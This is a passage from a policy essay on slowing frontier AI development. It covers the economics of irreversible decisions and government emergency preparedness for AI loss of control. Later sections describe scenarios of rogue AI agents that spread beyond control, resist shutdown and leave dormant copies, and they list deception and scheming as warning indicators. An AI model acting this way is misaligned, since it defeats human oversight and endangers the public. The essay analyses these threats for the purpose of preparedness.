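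By Amodei's estimate, the United States could gain six to 12 months by acting alone, which is at or below the low end of his "extra year or two." That helps explain why he combines pacing with chip export controls and better protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. If these measures slow Chinese companies, the US lead lasts longer.

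The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed without American frontier models to follow. If they progress partly by copying those models, they would slow down too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does when it comes to whether China would advance the frontier itself. If he is right, the United States could slow down for longer, but nobody can be sure how China would respond until the United States tries it.

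### Cheating, exit conditions and the jump at the end

Records of computing use can reveal a huge training run but not a better training method. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, then after three years a company under a fixed limit could train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. An inspector would therefore need to see a company's research as well as its chips. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees to Anthropic's new models. Mowshowitz says AI companies have not provided everything they promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets.

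A slowdown can still work even if some cheating goes unnoticed. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little if lawful projects had millions and were still advancing slowly. The same project would matter much more under a complete ban, because even a small project could take the lead. A moderate slowdown may therefore need less thorough inspection than a total halt.

The lack of exit conditions is easier to fix, at least in principle. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without these details, companies could lift the limit as soon as it became expensive, or governments could keep it long after it had served its purpose. Pachocki agrees that the standard has to state what companies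 must achieve before they go further. One possible test for a monitor would be how much deliberate sabotage it catches when its operators don't know where the sabotage is.

Ending the limit could be dangerous. Suppose companies hold capability at a fixed level for a year but keep buying chips and improving their methods. If the capability they could reach doubles every four months, by the end of the year they could build a model eight times as capable as the limit allowed. If the threshold for serious harm is at five times the limit, the first unrestricted model could cross it, with no intermediate model in which people could have seen warning signs.

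Regulators can reduce this jump by raising the limit in steps and requiring companies to test a model at each step. Pachocki suggests a similar series of limits, with conditions for passing each. Governments could also restrict the number of new AI chips, though that would cost more. A waiting period between generations should lead to a smaller jump than a fixed limit, because companies keep building and studying new models in the meantime.

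### Who gains from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that large companies would write the rules and then use them to keep others out. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office," a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't mention the officials who could switch it off.

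Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small company like Argil would not have to follow it unless it wanted to compete at the frontier. A slowdown could protect the companies already there, and investors may have expected that protection. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, though they had fallen below their initial price the week before. Amodei can point to the sacrifices Anthropic has made, including postponing a training run. But Mowshowitz notes that, according to the company's share prospectus, the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

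Le Pogam's concern about officials is harder to answer. An authority that can see and stop every large training run could use that power against a government's critics or in favour of its friends. Judges could review its orders, and the law could make each order expire after a fixed time. But the authority would need to be able to stop a run before defending the decision, or appeals would add to the reaction time.

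### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government supports a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times confirmed in November that he still opposed broad restrictions. Democrats won the midterm elections that month, so Congress may be more willing to pass a law, but Trump could veto it.

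China also rejected Amodei's September proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global decisions about the technology. This points to a conflict within Amodei's plan, because the export controls that give the United States more time to slow down alone also give China a reason to distrust any offer of a joint slowdown.

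The US and Chinese governments have agreed on something narrower, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set it up. The hotline could speed up detection and give officials some practice in working together, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

A slowdown would also take time to begin. If Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and it took effect as quickly as New York's frontier AI law, the slowdown would begin in November 2028. Capability that doubles every four months would grow about 45-fold in those 22 months. Companies could agree to slow down sooner, but they would need a way to check on each other and the government's help with competition law.

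### Time that nobody uses

Extra time helps only if safeguards improve during it. Suppose researchers need three years to make a dangerous model safe, and the model is 18 months away. Halving the speed of AI development gives them three years, which is just enough if they start at once and keep working at the same pace. If they wait six months, the model will be ready before they finish. They may also depend on the newest models for help, so slowing the models would slow their work too. Anthropic exempts safety work from its waiting period, which should reduce this problem. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

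Slower progress also doesn't show planners where the threshold is. Suppose they believe serious harm begins at a capability level of 100 and set the trigger at 35, but it actually begins at 25. If capability is now at 10, it will reach 25 in a little over five months with a four-month doubling time, or ten and a half months with an eight-month doubling time. In both cases it crosses the real threshold before it reaches the trigger.

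More time between models gives evaluators a better chance of finding the mistake, provided they know what to look for. Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities he expects between 0.70 and 0.68. A limit at 0.70 would keep models out of that range, but companies would have to accept it before anyone could tell them what danger they were avoiding.

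## Acting before the warning comes

A company that stops at a limit before anyone can identify the danger beyond it is taking a precaution it may not need. Adaptive planning includes some early precautions, such as hedging and shaping actions, but as a supplement to monitoring. Where a mistake can't be undone and the warning may come too late, early precautions have to provide most of the protection. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such precautions are worth the money. That depends on how people learn about the danger as well as on how bad it is.

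### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by the French economist Claude Henry the same year examined irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, planners compare the average result of developing the land with the average result of preserving it, and choose the better one. This leaves out the option of preserving the land for now and deciding later.

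The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. If it waits to find out, it can still choose to keep or clear the forest, but if it clears the forest now, it can't use anything it learns later. Quasi-option value is the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting can improve the average result, so this value exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk.

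The OECD notes that waiting has this value only if it can reduce the ignorance. The value can also be small. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system for two periods and earn 10 in each. The system has a 10% chance of being harmful. If the company deploys it at once, everyone learns after the first period whether it is harmful, and the company withdraws it if it is.

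In the first case, the harm costs 20 and stops when the company withdraws the system. If the system is safe, the company earns 20 over the two periods. If it is harmful, the company earns 10 and the harm costs 20, for a net result of −10. Deploying immediately therefore averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−10) = 17. The company could instead wait one period for outside evidence, perhaps from laboratory tests or another country's experience. It would then deploy only a safe system, for one period, and average 0.9 × 10 = 9.

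Now suppose the harm is permanent and causes a loss of 200. Deploying at once yields 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 200) = −1, while waiting still yields 9. Whether the harm is repairable or permanent, and whether the company deploys or waits, it knows the truth by the second period and averages 9 from then on. The results differ only because of the first period, when deploying is worth 8 on average if the harm is repairable and −10 if it is permanent.

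| Average result | Deploy at once | Trial at one-tenth scale | Wait, with outside evidence | Wait, if only deployment teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 20 that stops on withdrawal | 17 | 9.8 | 9 | 8 |
| Permanent harm of 200 that shrinks with scale | −1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Permanent harm of 200 at any scale | −1 | −10 | 9 | 0 |

The last two columns show the value of outside evidence. If a company can learn only by deploying, it learns nothing by waiting until the second period. With the repairable harm, it would deploy anyway and average 8, so outside evidence is worth 1. With the permanent harm, a single period of deployment would lose 10 on average, so the company would never deploy and would get 0, which makes outside evidence worth 9.

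A small trial works well only if the harm shrinks with it. At one-tenth scale, the company earns 1 in the first period, and a harm that shrinks in proportion costs 20 instead of 200. The average is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (1 − 20) = 8, almost as good as waiting for outside evidence and far better than waiting when there is none. But if thieves need only one copy of a model, giving it to a tenth as many customers may not reduce the loss at all. The trial then risks the full 200 for a tenth of the earnings, and the average falls to −10, the worst result in the table.

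The trial also has to be informative. The table assumes that it always exposes a harmful system. If it does so only with probability d, and the company deploys fully whenever the trial finds nothing, the average in the second row becomes 17d − 9. The trial then has to expose a harmful system at least 53% of the time to be better than never deploying. A trial at one-tenth scale with a one-in-ten chance of revealing the problem is worse than never deploying, because it gives the company false confidence.

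All of this assumes the company knows the probability of harm, which under deep uncertainty it doesn't. With a permanent harm of 200, deploying at once is better only if the probability is below 5%. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes rules that need no probabilities, such as judging each action by its worst outcome. Under that rule, the company couldn't deploy even if the chance of harm were one in a million. Comparing the two possible mistakes is probably more useful. If the true probability is 2%, a company that waits loses 6 compared with deploying at once, and if it is 20%, a company that deploys at once loses 30 compared with waiting. A company that can't choose between those two estimates therefore has a fairly good reason to wait.

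### Precaution can be irreversible too

The example counts only one kind of permanent loss. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms usually can't recover what they have spent on an investment, so they may do better to wait for more information about prices and costs. The same reasoning applies to an expensive safeguard that has no other use, because the money can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, lists sunk investments alongside global warming and altered ecosystems as irreversible changes.

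Forgone benefits can also be permanent. If a medical AI system would have saved patients this year, releasing it next year doesn't bring them back. Suppose that waiting causes an additional permanent loss of 12 in the example. The value of waiting then falls from 9 to −3, and deploying at once becomes the better choice at −1, even though it still risks a permanent harm of 200.

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. A government that acts early may spend money it can't recover, while one that waits lets warming continue. Charles Kolstad studied this conflict in the 1990s and found that the sunk cost of emission controls could matter more, so the prospect of learning could justify somewhat weaker controls at first. A government that has allowed slightly too many emissions can usually compensate by cutting more later, but not if the climate resembles a lake close to its tipping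 point. Pindyck applied his work on investment to environmental policy and concluded that the two effects oppose each other and that which one is larger depends on the case.

Even with a single irreversibility, theory doesn't always favour caution. The economist Larry Epstein showed this in 1980. Let x be the size of today's commitment, p the beliefs people will hold once new evidence arrives, and V(x, p) the best result they can then achieve. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state his condition as follows:

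- If ∂V/∂x is concave in p, the prospect of better evidence calls for a commitment today that is no larger than before.
- If ∂V/∂x is convex in p, it calls for one that is no smaller.

In one of Epstein's examples, a firm has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they can't, the firm may buy more, because it needs the machines to take advantage of a high price. A government that expects to learn more about AI faces a similar choice. It may want fewer inspectors now if it can hire them quickly later, or more if only experienced inspectors could act on what it learns.

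Narain and colleagues think that economists have overstated the importance of the exceptions. They show that some conditions others had called necessary for the cautious result are only sufficient, and they consider the remaining counterexamples special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the cautious result holds widely, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Planners still need to compare the losses on each side, because a rule of thumb that favours flexibility doesn't determine which kind to protect.

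### Economic models of AI adoption

The best-known model of these choices for AI supports delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. A sector should adopt once

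gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so a sector should adopt only if this year's gain exceeds 0.5% of the lasting loss.

Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. With these numbers, μ falls to about 8% after twenty quiet years and 3% after forty. Adoption should therefore start slowly, with the least dangerous sectors first, and accelerate later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

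A better technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g), where ρ is the discount rate. At their discount rate of 4%, this is about 71 for the technology that improves more slowly and 500 for the one that improves faster. Delay also sacrifices less, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future.

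The figure of 500 arises because 3.8% is so close to 4%, so the 60 years shouldn't be taken literally. The example also starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the first years. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, since faster improvement then justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

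The direction of the result depends mainly on the assumption that people learn about the danger over time, regardless of how much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody can discover the harm if nobody adopts it.

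When people can withdraw the technology, learning by doing favours deploying early, even at an expected initial loss. In the worked example with the repairable harm of 20, suppose the chance of harm is 60%. The company then loses 2 on average in the first period. By the second period it knows whether the system is safe, and the 40% chance that it is safe is worth 4. Deploying at once is therefore worth 2 overall, while a company that refuses to start gets nothing.

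Irreversible adoption changes this. Suppose a system earns 10 a period, does harm of 30 a period if it is dangerous, and can't be withdrawn from wherever people already use it. With a 30% chance of danger, the average gain is slightly positive, so a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt it everywhere. In Gans's model, a government that expects to learn by doing should instead start at about 58% of full adoption. With a 34% chance, the average gain is slightly negative, so a government that expected to learn nothing would never start, but one that expects to learn by doing should still start at about 48%.

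Neither assumption about learning fits AI completely. Laboratory tests can reveal a model's hacking skills before release, but they are much worse at revealing how pupils will study when a machine can write their essays. Gans gives education and social media as cases where the effects emerge only in use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he also argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice is dangerous in the case described in the third row of the table. His model excludes this case by assuming that harm is proportional to adoption.

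A regulator must also deal with companies that know more than it does and bear only part of the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing AI according to its expected harm doesn't fully solve this, because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

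*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning, from scaling the technology up and from letting time pass, in one model. Some side effects, like those of leaded petrol, appear only after enough scale and time. The regulator caps how far the technology may grow in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company pays no tax or penalty if it stays within the cap.

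This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever extra information the company has, as long as the company is at least as eager to scale up as society is. If such a company stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and its restraint benefits everyone. A tax or penalty below the cap would distort that choice. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, provided the technology has only a finite number of possible levels. That property is attractive because AI companies have often rewritten their own commitments.

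The guarantee still requires the regulator to know the initial probability of danger and how large the harm would be, and to be able to enforce the cap. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe the level of technology. Waiting is safe in the sense that the company can stop at its current level, but it can't return to a lower one. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, applies this irreversibility to research as well as deployment: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to."

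### Resilience against anticipation

Gans's model formalises part of an older argument. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two strategies, anticipation and resilience. A society can try to predict and prevent dangers, or it can build up its general ability to recover, through wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, and learn from mistakes as they happen. Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on anticipation, because forbidding every trial that might lead to an error also prevents discoveries that would have made people safer.

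Wildavsky had a good point about hypothetical dangers, because there are always more of them than a society can afford to prevent. Money spent on the wrong one isn't available for the right one, whereas a well-staffed hospital helps in almost any emergency. Before COVID-19, for example, Britain had prepared for pandemic influenza, a similar but different danger. Wildavsky still accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger with confidence and know how to prevent it.

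The remaining case, and the most important one here, is a danger that people can't predict well and couldn't recover from. Resilience fails there because the means of recovery may not survive the harm. Liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it occurs, has a similar problem. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody can collect from it after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

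Anticipation also needs limits, and calling a harm "irreversible" isn't enough to set them. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. He finds it more useful to define irreversibility as either a loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures, or the loss of something so distinctive that money can't replace it, such as a species. The gradual loss of people's influence over society would be irreversible in both senses.

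Elsewhere Sunstein has defended extra precautions against harms that are both irreversible and catastrophic, but he rejects a general rule that society should avoid every possible harm. Such a rule would contradict itself, because precautions carry risks too. For example, using a promising diagnostic system might cause deaths, but so might withholding it, so the rule would forbid a hospital to do either. For AI, this suggests reserving the most expensive precautions for the harms in the lower right of the earlier table, which come without warning and can't be undone.

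### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2025, the argument between resilience and anticipation reappeared as a dispute about evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called in *Science* for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They wanted governments to use existing evidence and produce more, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

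Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this general line of thinking in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence should guide policy, but warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies control much of the relevant evidence, and new or hard-to-measure harms produce little of it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more research to delay regulation. They therefore want governments to begin with rules designed to reveal risks, and they list fifteen goals for such rules, including registration, documentation and independent audits.

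The two sides overlap more than the titles suggest, since both support disclosure and outside scrutiny. These measures provide evidence from sources other than deployment. In the worked example, having such evidence raised the value of waiting from 0 to 9 when the harm was permanent. The measures also cost little and a legislature can repeal them, so a government needs little proof of danger before adopting them.

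The disagreement is sharper for expensive restrictions. It is reasonable to ask for evidence of a repairable harm before banning a useful product, but when a harm is permanent, the first conclusive evidence may be the harm itself. In that case, a government can ask developers to show that a system is safe, which is in effect the standard OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra in August. But no test can prove that a system has no dangers, so the government would have to say what level of assurance is sufficient to keep the requirement from becoming a ban that nobody voted for.

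### Tasks that cannot wait

People who expect very capable AI sometimes propose a different kind of delay, leaving difficult problems for the AI to solve. They argue that other preparations won't matter if superintelligent AI is badly aligned, and that a well-aligned one will do the remaining work better than people could. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this as a general rule but accept it for some tasks, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which adds little if AI will soon search far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that shape people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late, though they would like at least a few experts to follow these technologies.

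Other tasks lose most of their value if people postpone them:

- Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country. More powerful AI couldn't then restore the balance, because the same group would control it.
- Some early decisions set lasting precedents. Countries are now establishing norms for autonomous weapons, and they may reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has remained in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.
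- Some preparations are slow for reasons that AI can't easily remove. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn a subject, and political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years. Whoever holds those positions when superintelligence arrives will probably have obtained them beforehand.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

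The last of these is the most time-sensitive and the hardest to carry out. A winner that no longer wants to share may be able to break its promise, so the loser would need to keep control of some means of enforcing the agreement. The argument is stronger within a democracy, where almost everyone can agree now that no small group should be able to seize the government, and where courts and legislatures can write that into law before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking it.

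Sometimes the urgent task is to postpone a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, so that people can consider, with the help of better AI, how to govern what lies there. This is another example of quasi-option value, because the probes would be very hard to recall and people would lose little from a short delay compared with what they might learn.

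*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and that people can miss important opportunities by delaying. Whether to defer a task to future AI therefore depends on timing as much as difficulty. The AI has to arrive before the problem does, people have to trust its answer enough to use it, and enough time has to remain to carry it out. A government that needs five years to create a new institution can't assume that better advice in the fourth year will make up for a late start.

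Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. But some options exclude others. A country that keeps the option of stopping AI development may give up the option of leading it, and a law that keeps officials free to act quickly also makes it easier for them to act badly. Planners can spend resources to keep a particular choice open until a particular date, but they have to decide which choice matters most before they have the evidence that would make the decision easy.

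## Preparing the response before it is needed

The ability to respond quickly is nearly always worth preserving. Governments can do this by deciding before any alarm who will act, and with what powers and tools. This mainly shortens the decision and implementation stages. Those stages were only a small part of the delay before England's lockdown in 2020, so a good plan also has to speed up confirmation.

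### What a government would have to be able to do

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Mengesha and colleagues instead borrow capability-based planning from defence, where planners ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. In August 2026 they published a pilot covering four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

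They varied each kind of crisis along three either-or axes, giving eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether the capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. Declaring the axes in advance makes it harder to pick only familiar scenarios. An American list of planning scenarios had this problem. Terrorism featured in 12 of its 15 scenarios, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

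The team listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. Raters place each action at the earliest point in the scenario when it is needed, a well-meaning government would agree to use it, and it could still reach its target. They then answer five questions.

| Rating | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
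| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the course of the crisis? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do? | 1 to 3 |

The small team had time to rate only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that all but one needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), both of which existing institutions can partly handle.

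In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were needed at once. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all would work would be only 28%. Even a 50% chance of success would require each to have about a 94% chance of working. In those scenarios, a government that had prepared eight or nine of the capabilities might be little better off than one that had prepared none.

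Mengesha and colleagues also ranked the capabilities under several possible goals. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them, so a government could start with these two before deciding how much risk to accept. The ranking changed when the team counted only actions that could decide the outcome, with mobilising institutions qualifying in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%. One scenario, about winning a race to build advanced AI, had no indispensable capability, so either the list is incomplete or emergency response is unsuited to that problem.

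The team calls these numbers illustrative. It rated its own scenarios, chose the more severe one when several fitted, and mostly imagined worlds in which AI advances quickly, so it may well have overstated the need for preparation. Rating everything once would take up to about 9,000 judgements. The method also assumes a competent government and does not test what any actual government can do.

The pilot also gives no guidance on when to invest. Planners can partly fill this gap by counting the time needed to build a capability as reaction time. With a two-year reaction time, the trigger in the earlier illustration was a task length of two and a half hours, which AI has already passed. The real threshold is unknown, but a government seems to gain little by postponing cheap preparations, such as naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis.

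### Powers, information and plans

Several groups have proposed what a plan for responding to a loss of control of AI should contain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, summarises an October 2025 outline by Benjamin Boudreaux and others at RAND. The outline focuses on the institutions and governance such a plan requires.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focused mainly on legal powers in its September 2025 report. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao quotes the centre's warning that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The centre wants a law that would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to their models during an emergency. It also wants leading AI companies to take part in regular tests of the national response. But Britain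 now plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces an AI law, so a crisis could happen before the government has these powers.

The power to shut down a data centre is of little use if officials don't know where it is. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest that the US government work out beforehand what information and abilities it would need to halt a dangerous system quickly. They propose borrowing from counter-terrorism, pandemic planning and cybersecurity, where governments already prepare for urgent threats whose details they can't predict.

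Preparations also have to be maintained. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) proposes continuing emergency planning, testing and monitoring indefinitely once society has become vulnerable to a loss of control. If a government writes a plan and never updates it, the companies, models and phone numbers listed in it will no longer be current.

### What officials did in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with different groups, who played the US president's senior security advisers. The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A simulated week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

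The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they put a high value on identifying the attacker quickly. Delay could also let a rogue agent spread, since if its copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

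Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. If a government prepares these measures in advance, it can carry them out while investigators are still working. The stages of the reaction then overlap, which shortens the total reaction time.

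The players also found they lacked basic tools. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether a selective shutdown was possible. Some suggested building physical off-switches into machines, because a compromised system might not respond to a remote command.

The exercise can't show how long a real government would take to react. Each session lasted two hours, and the organisers revealed the attacker at a scheduled time. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. To measure reaction time, organisers would have to let officials investigate through their usual procedures and record how long each stage took.

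### When an incident becomes an emergency

Even a well-rehearsed plan needs a rule for when to start it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators to watch, including deception and scheming, so that engineers and executives can agree on responses before AI crosses a critical threshold.

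Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, go further and propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination. Three kinds of incident qualify before anyone has confirmed harm:

- An AI helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model's weights leave the developer's control.
- A developer loses control of a model.

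Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Such a rule shortens confirmation because officials only have to establish that the event happened and can assess its consequences later. By contrast, as Gomez and colleagues read California's AI law, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only after it has led to death, injury or property damage. By then, the thief may have made copies that nobody can retrieve.

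Irreversibility is a separate criterion in their scheme. Officials ask whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the affected systems and return society to its earlier state. The last may be impossible even after engineers have repaired all the technical damage.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. By those criteria, five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. One of the last three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. That result may have been right, but it means officials still have to establish AI's role before even the fastest rule can help.

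Many small harms can also add up to a large one. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. Someone who assessed each image separately might never raise an alarm, so the criteria group incidents with a common cause. Even when grouped, the images didn't reach the required severity in any single category of the numerical scale, which suggests that the decision to escalate depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

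Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm triggered by any such case would always be on. Gomez and colleagues would set a normal level and raise the alarm when the rate departs from it. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people. The companies hold these data and have little incentive to share them, so this kind of alarm probably requires a legal duty to report.

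### The time before a capability spreads

A dangerous capability usually appears first in one company's model, and others need time to reproduce it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has called this period an adaptation buffer, because society can use it to build defences. Its length depends partly on how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at about four months.

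For dangers that depend on wide access, the buffer adds to the warning time. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and capability doubles every four months. With a four-month buffer, work has to begin when the best model reaches 1/4 of the threshold, instead of 1/8. For a law that takes 22 months, work has to begin at about 1/23 of the threshold, instead of 1/45. Slow institutions still need to start long before the capability first appears.

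Companies can lengthen the useful part of the buffer by giving defenders early access. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, defenders who get access when internal use begins have ten months to prepare. A leak can shorten that time. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

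In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect restrictions on AI models to become less effective as the cost of training falls. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The researchers sort protective measures by the stage at which each one interrupts the harm. Against AI-written emails that trick employees into giving criminals access, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant misleading documents so that a thief gains less (remedy).

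People also have to put the defences in place, which can be slow even when there is no technical difficulty. WannaCry hit hospitals that had not installed a fix released two months earlier. A similar delay could use up half of a four-month buffer. There may be no buffer at all if the danger comes from the first company's own model or from the people who control it.

### Automatic and AI-assisted responses

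An automatic response does not wait for a human decision, which matters if an incident develops faster than people can decide. Xavier (2026) proposes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that public bodies set triggers that automatically tighten access to AI or suspend its use. Senior officials would approve the escalation thresholds beforehand. Xavier has not tested the scheme.

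Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as trading agents that drain a market of cash before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem, and operators can soon switch them back on. An AI that deliberately resists control needs a different response, because it may leave dormant copies that restart once restrictions end. Officials would have to escalate step by step and remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. At the extreme, they might shut down power supplies, which could kill many people, so an automatic rule that could do this by mistake would be a serious danger.

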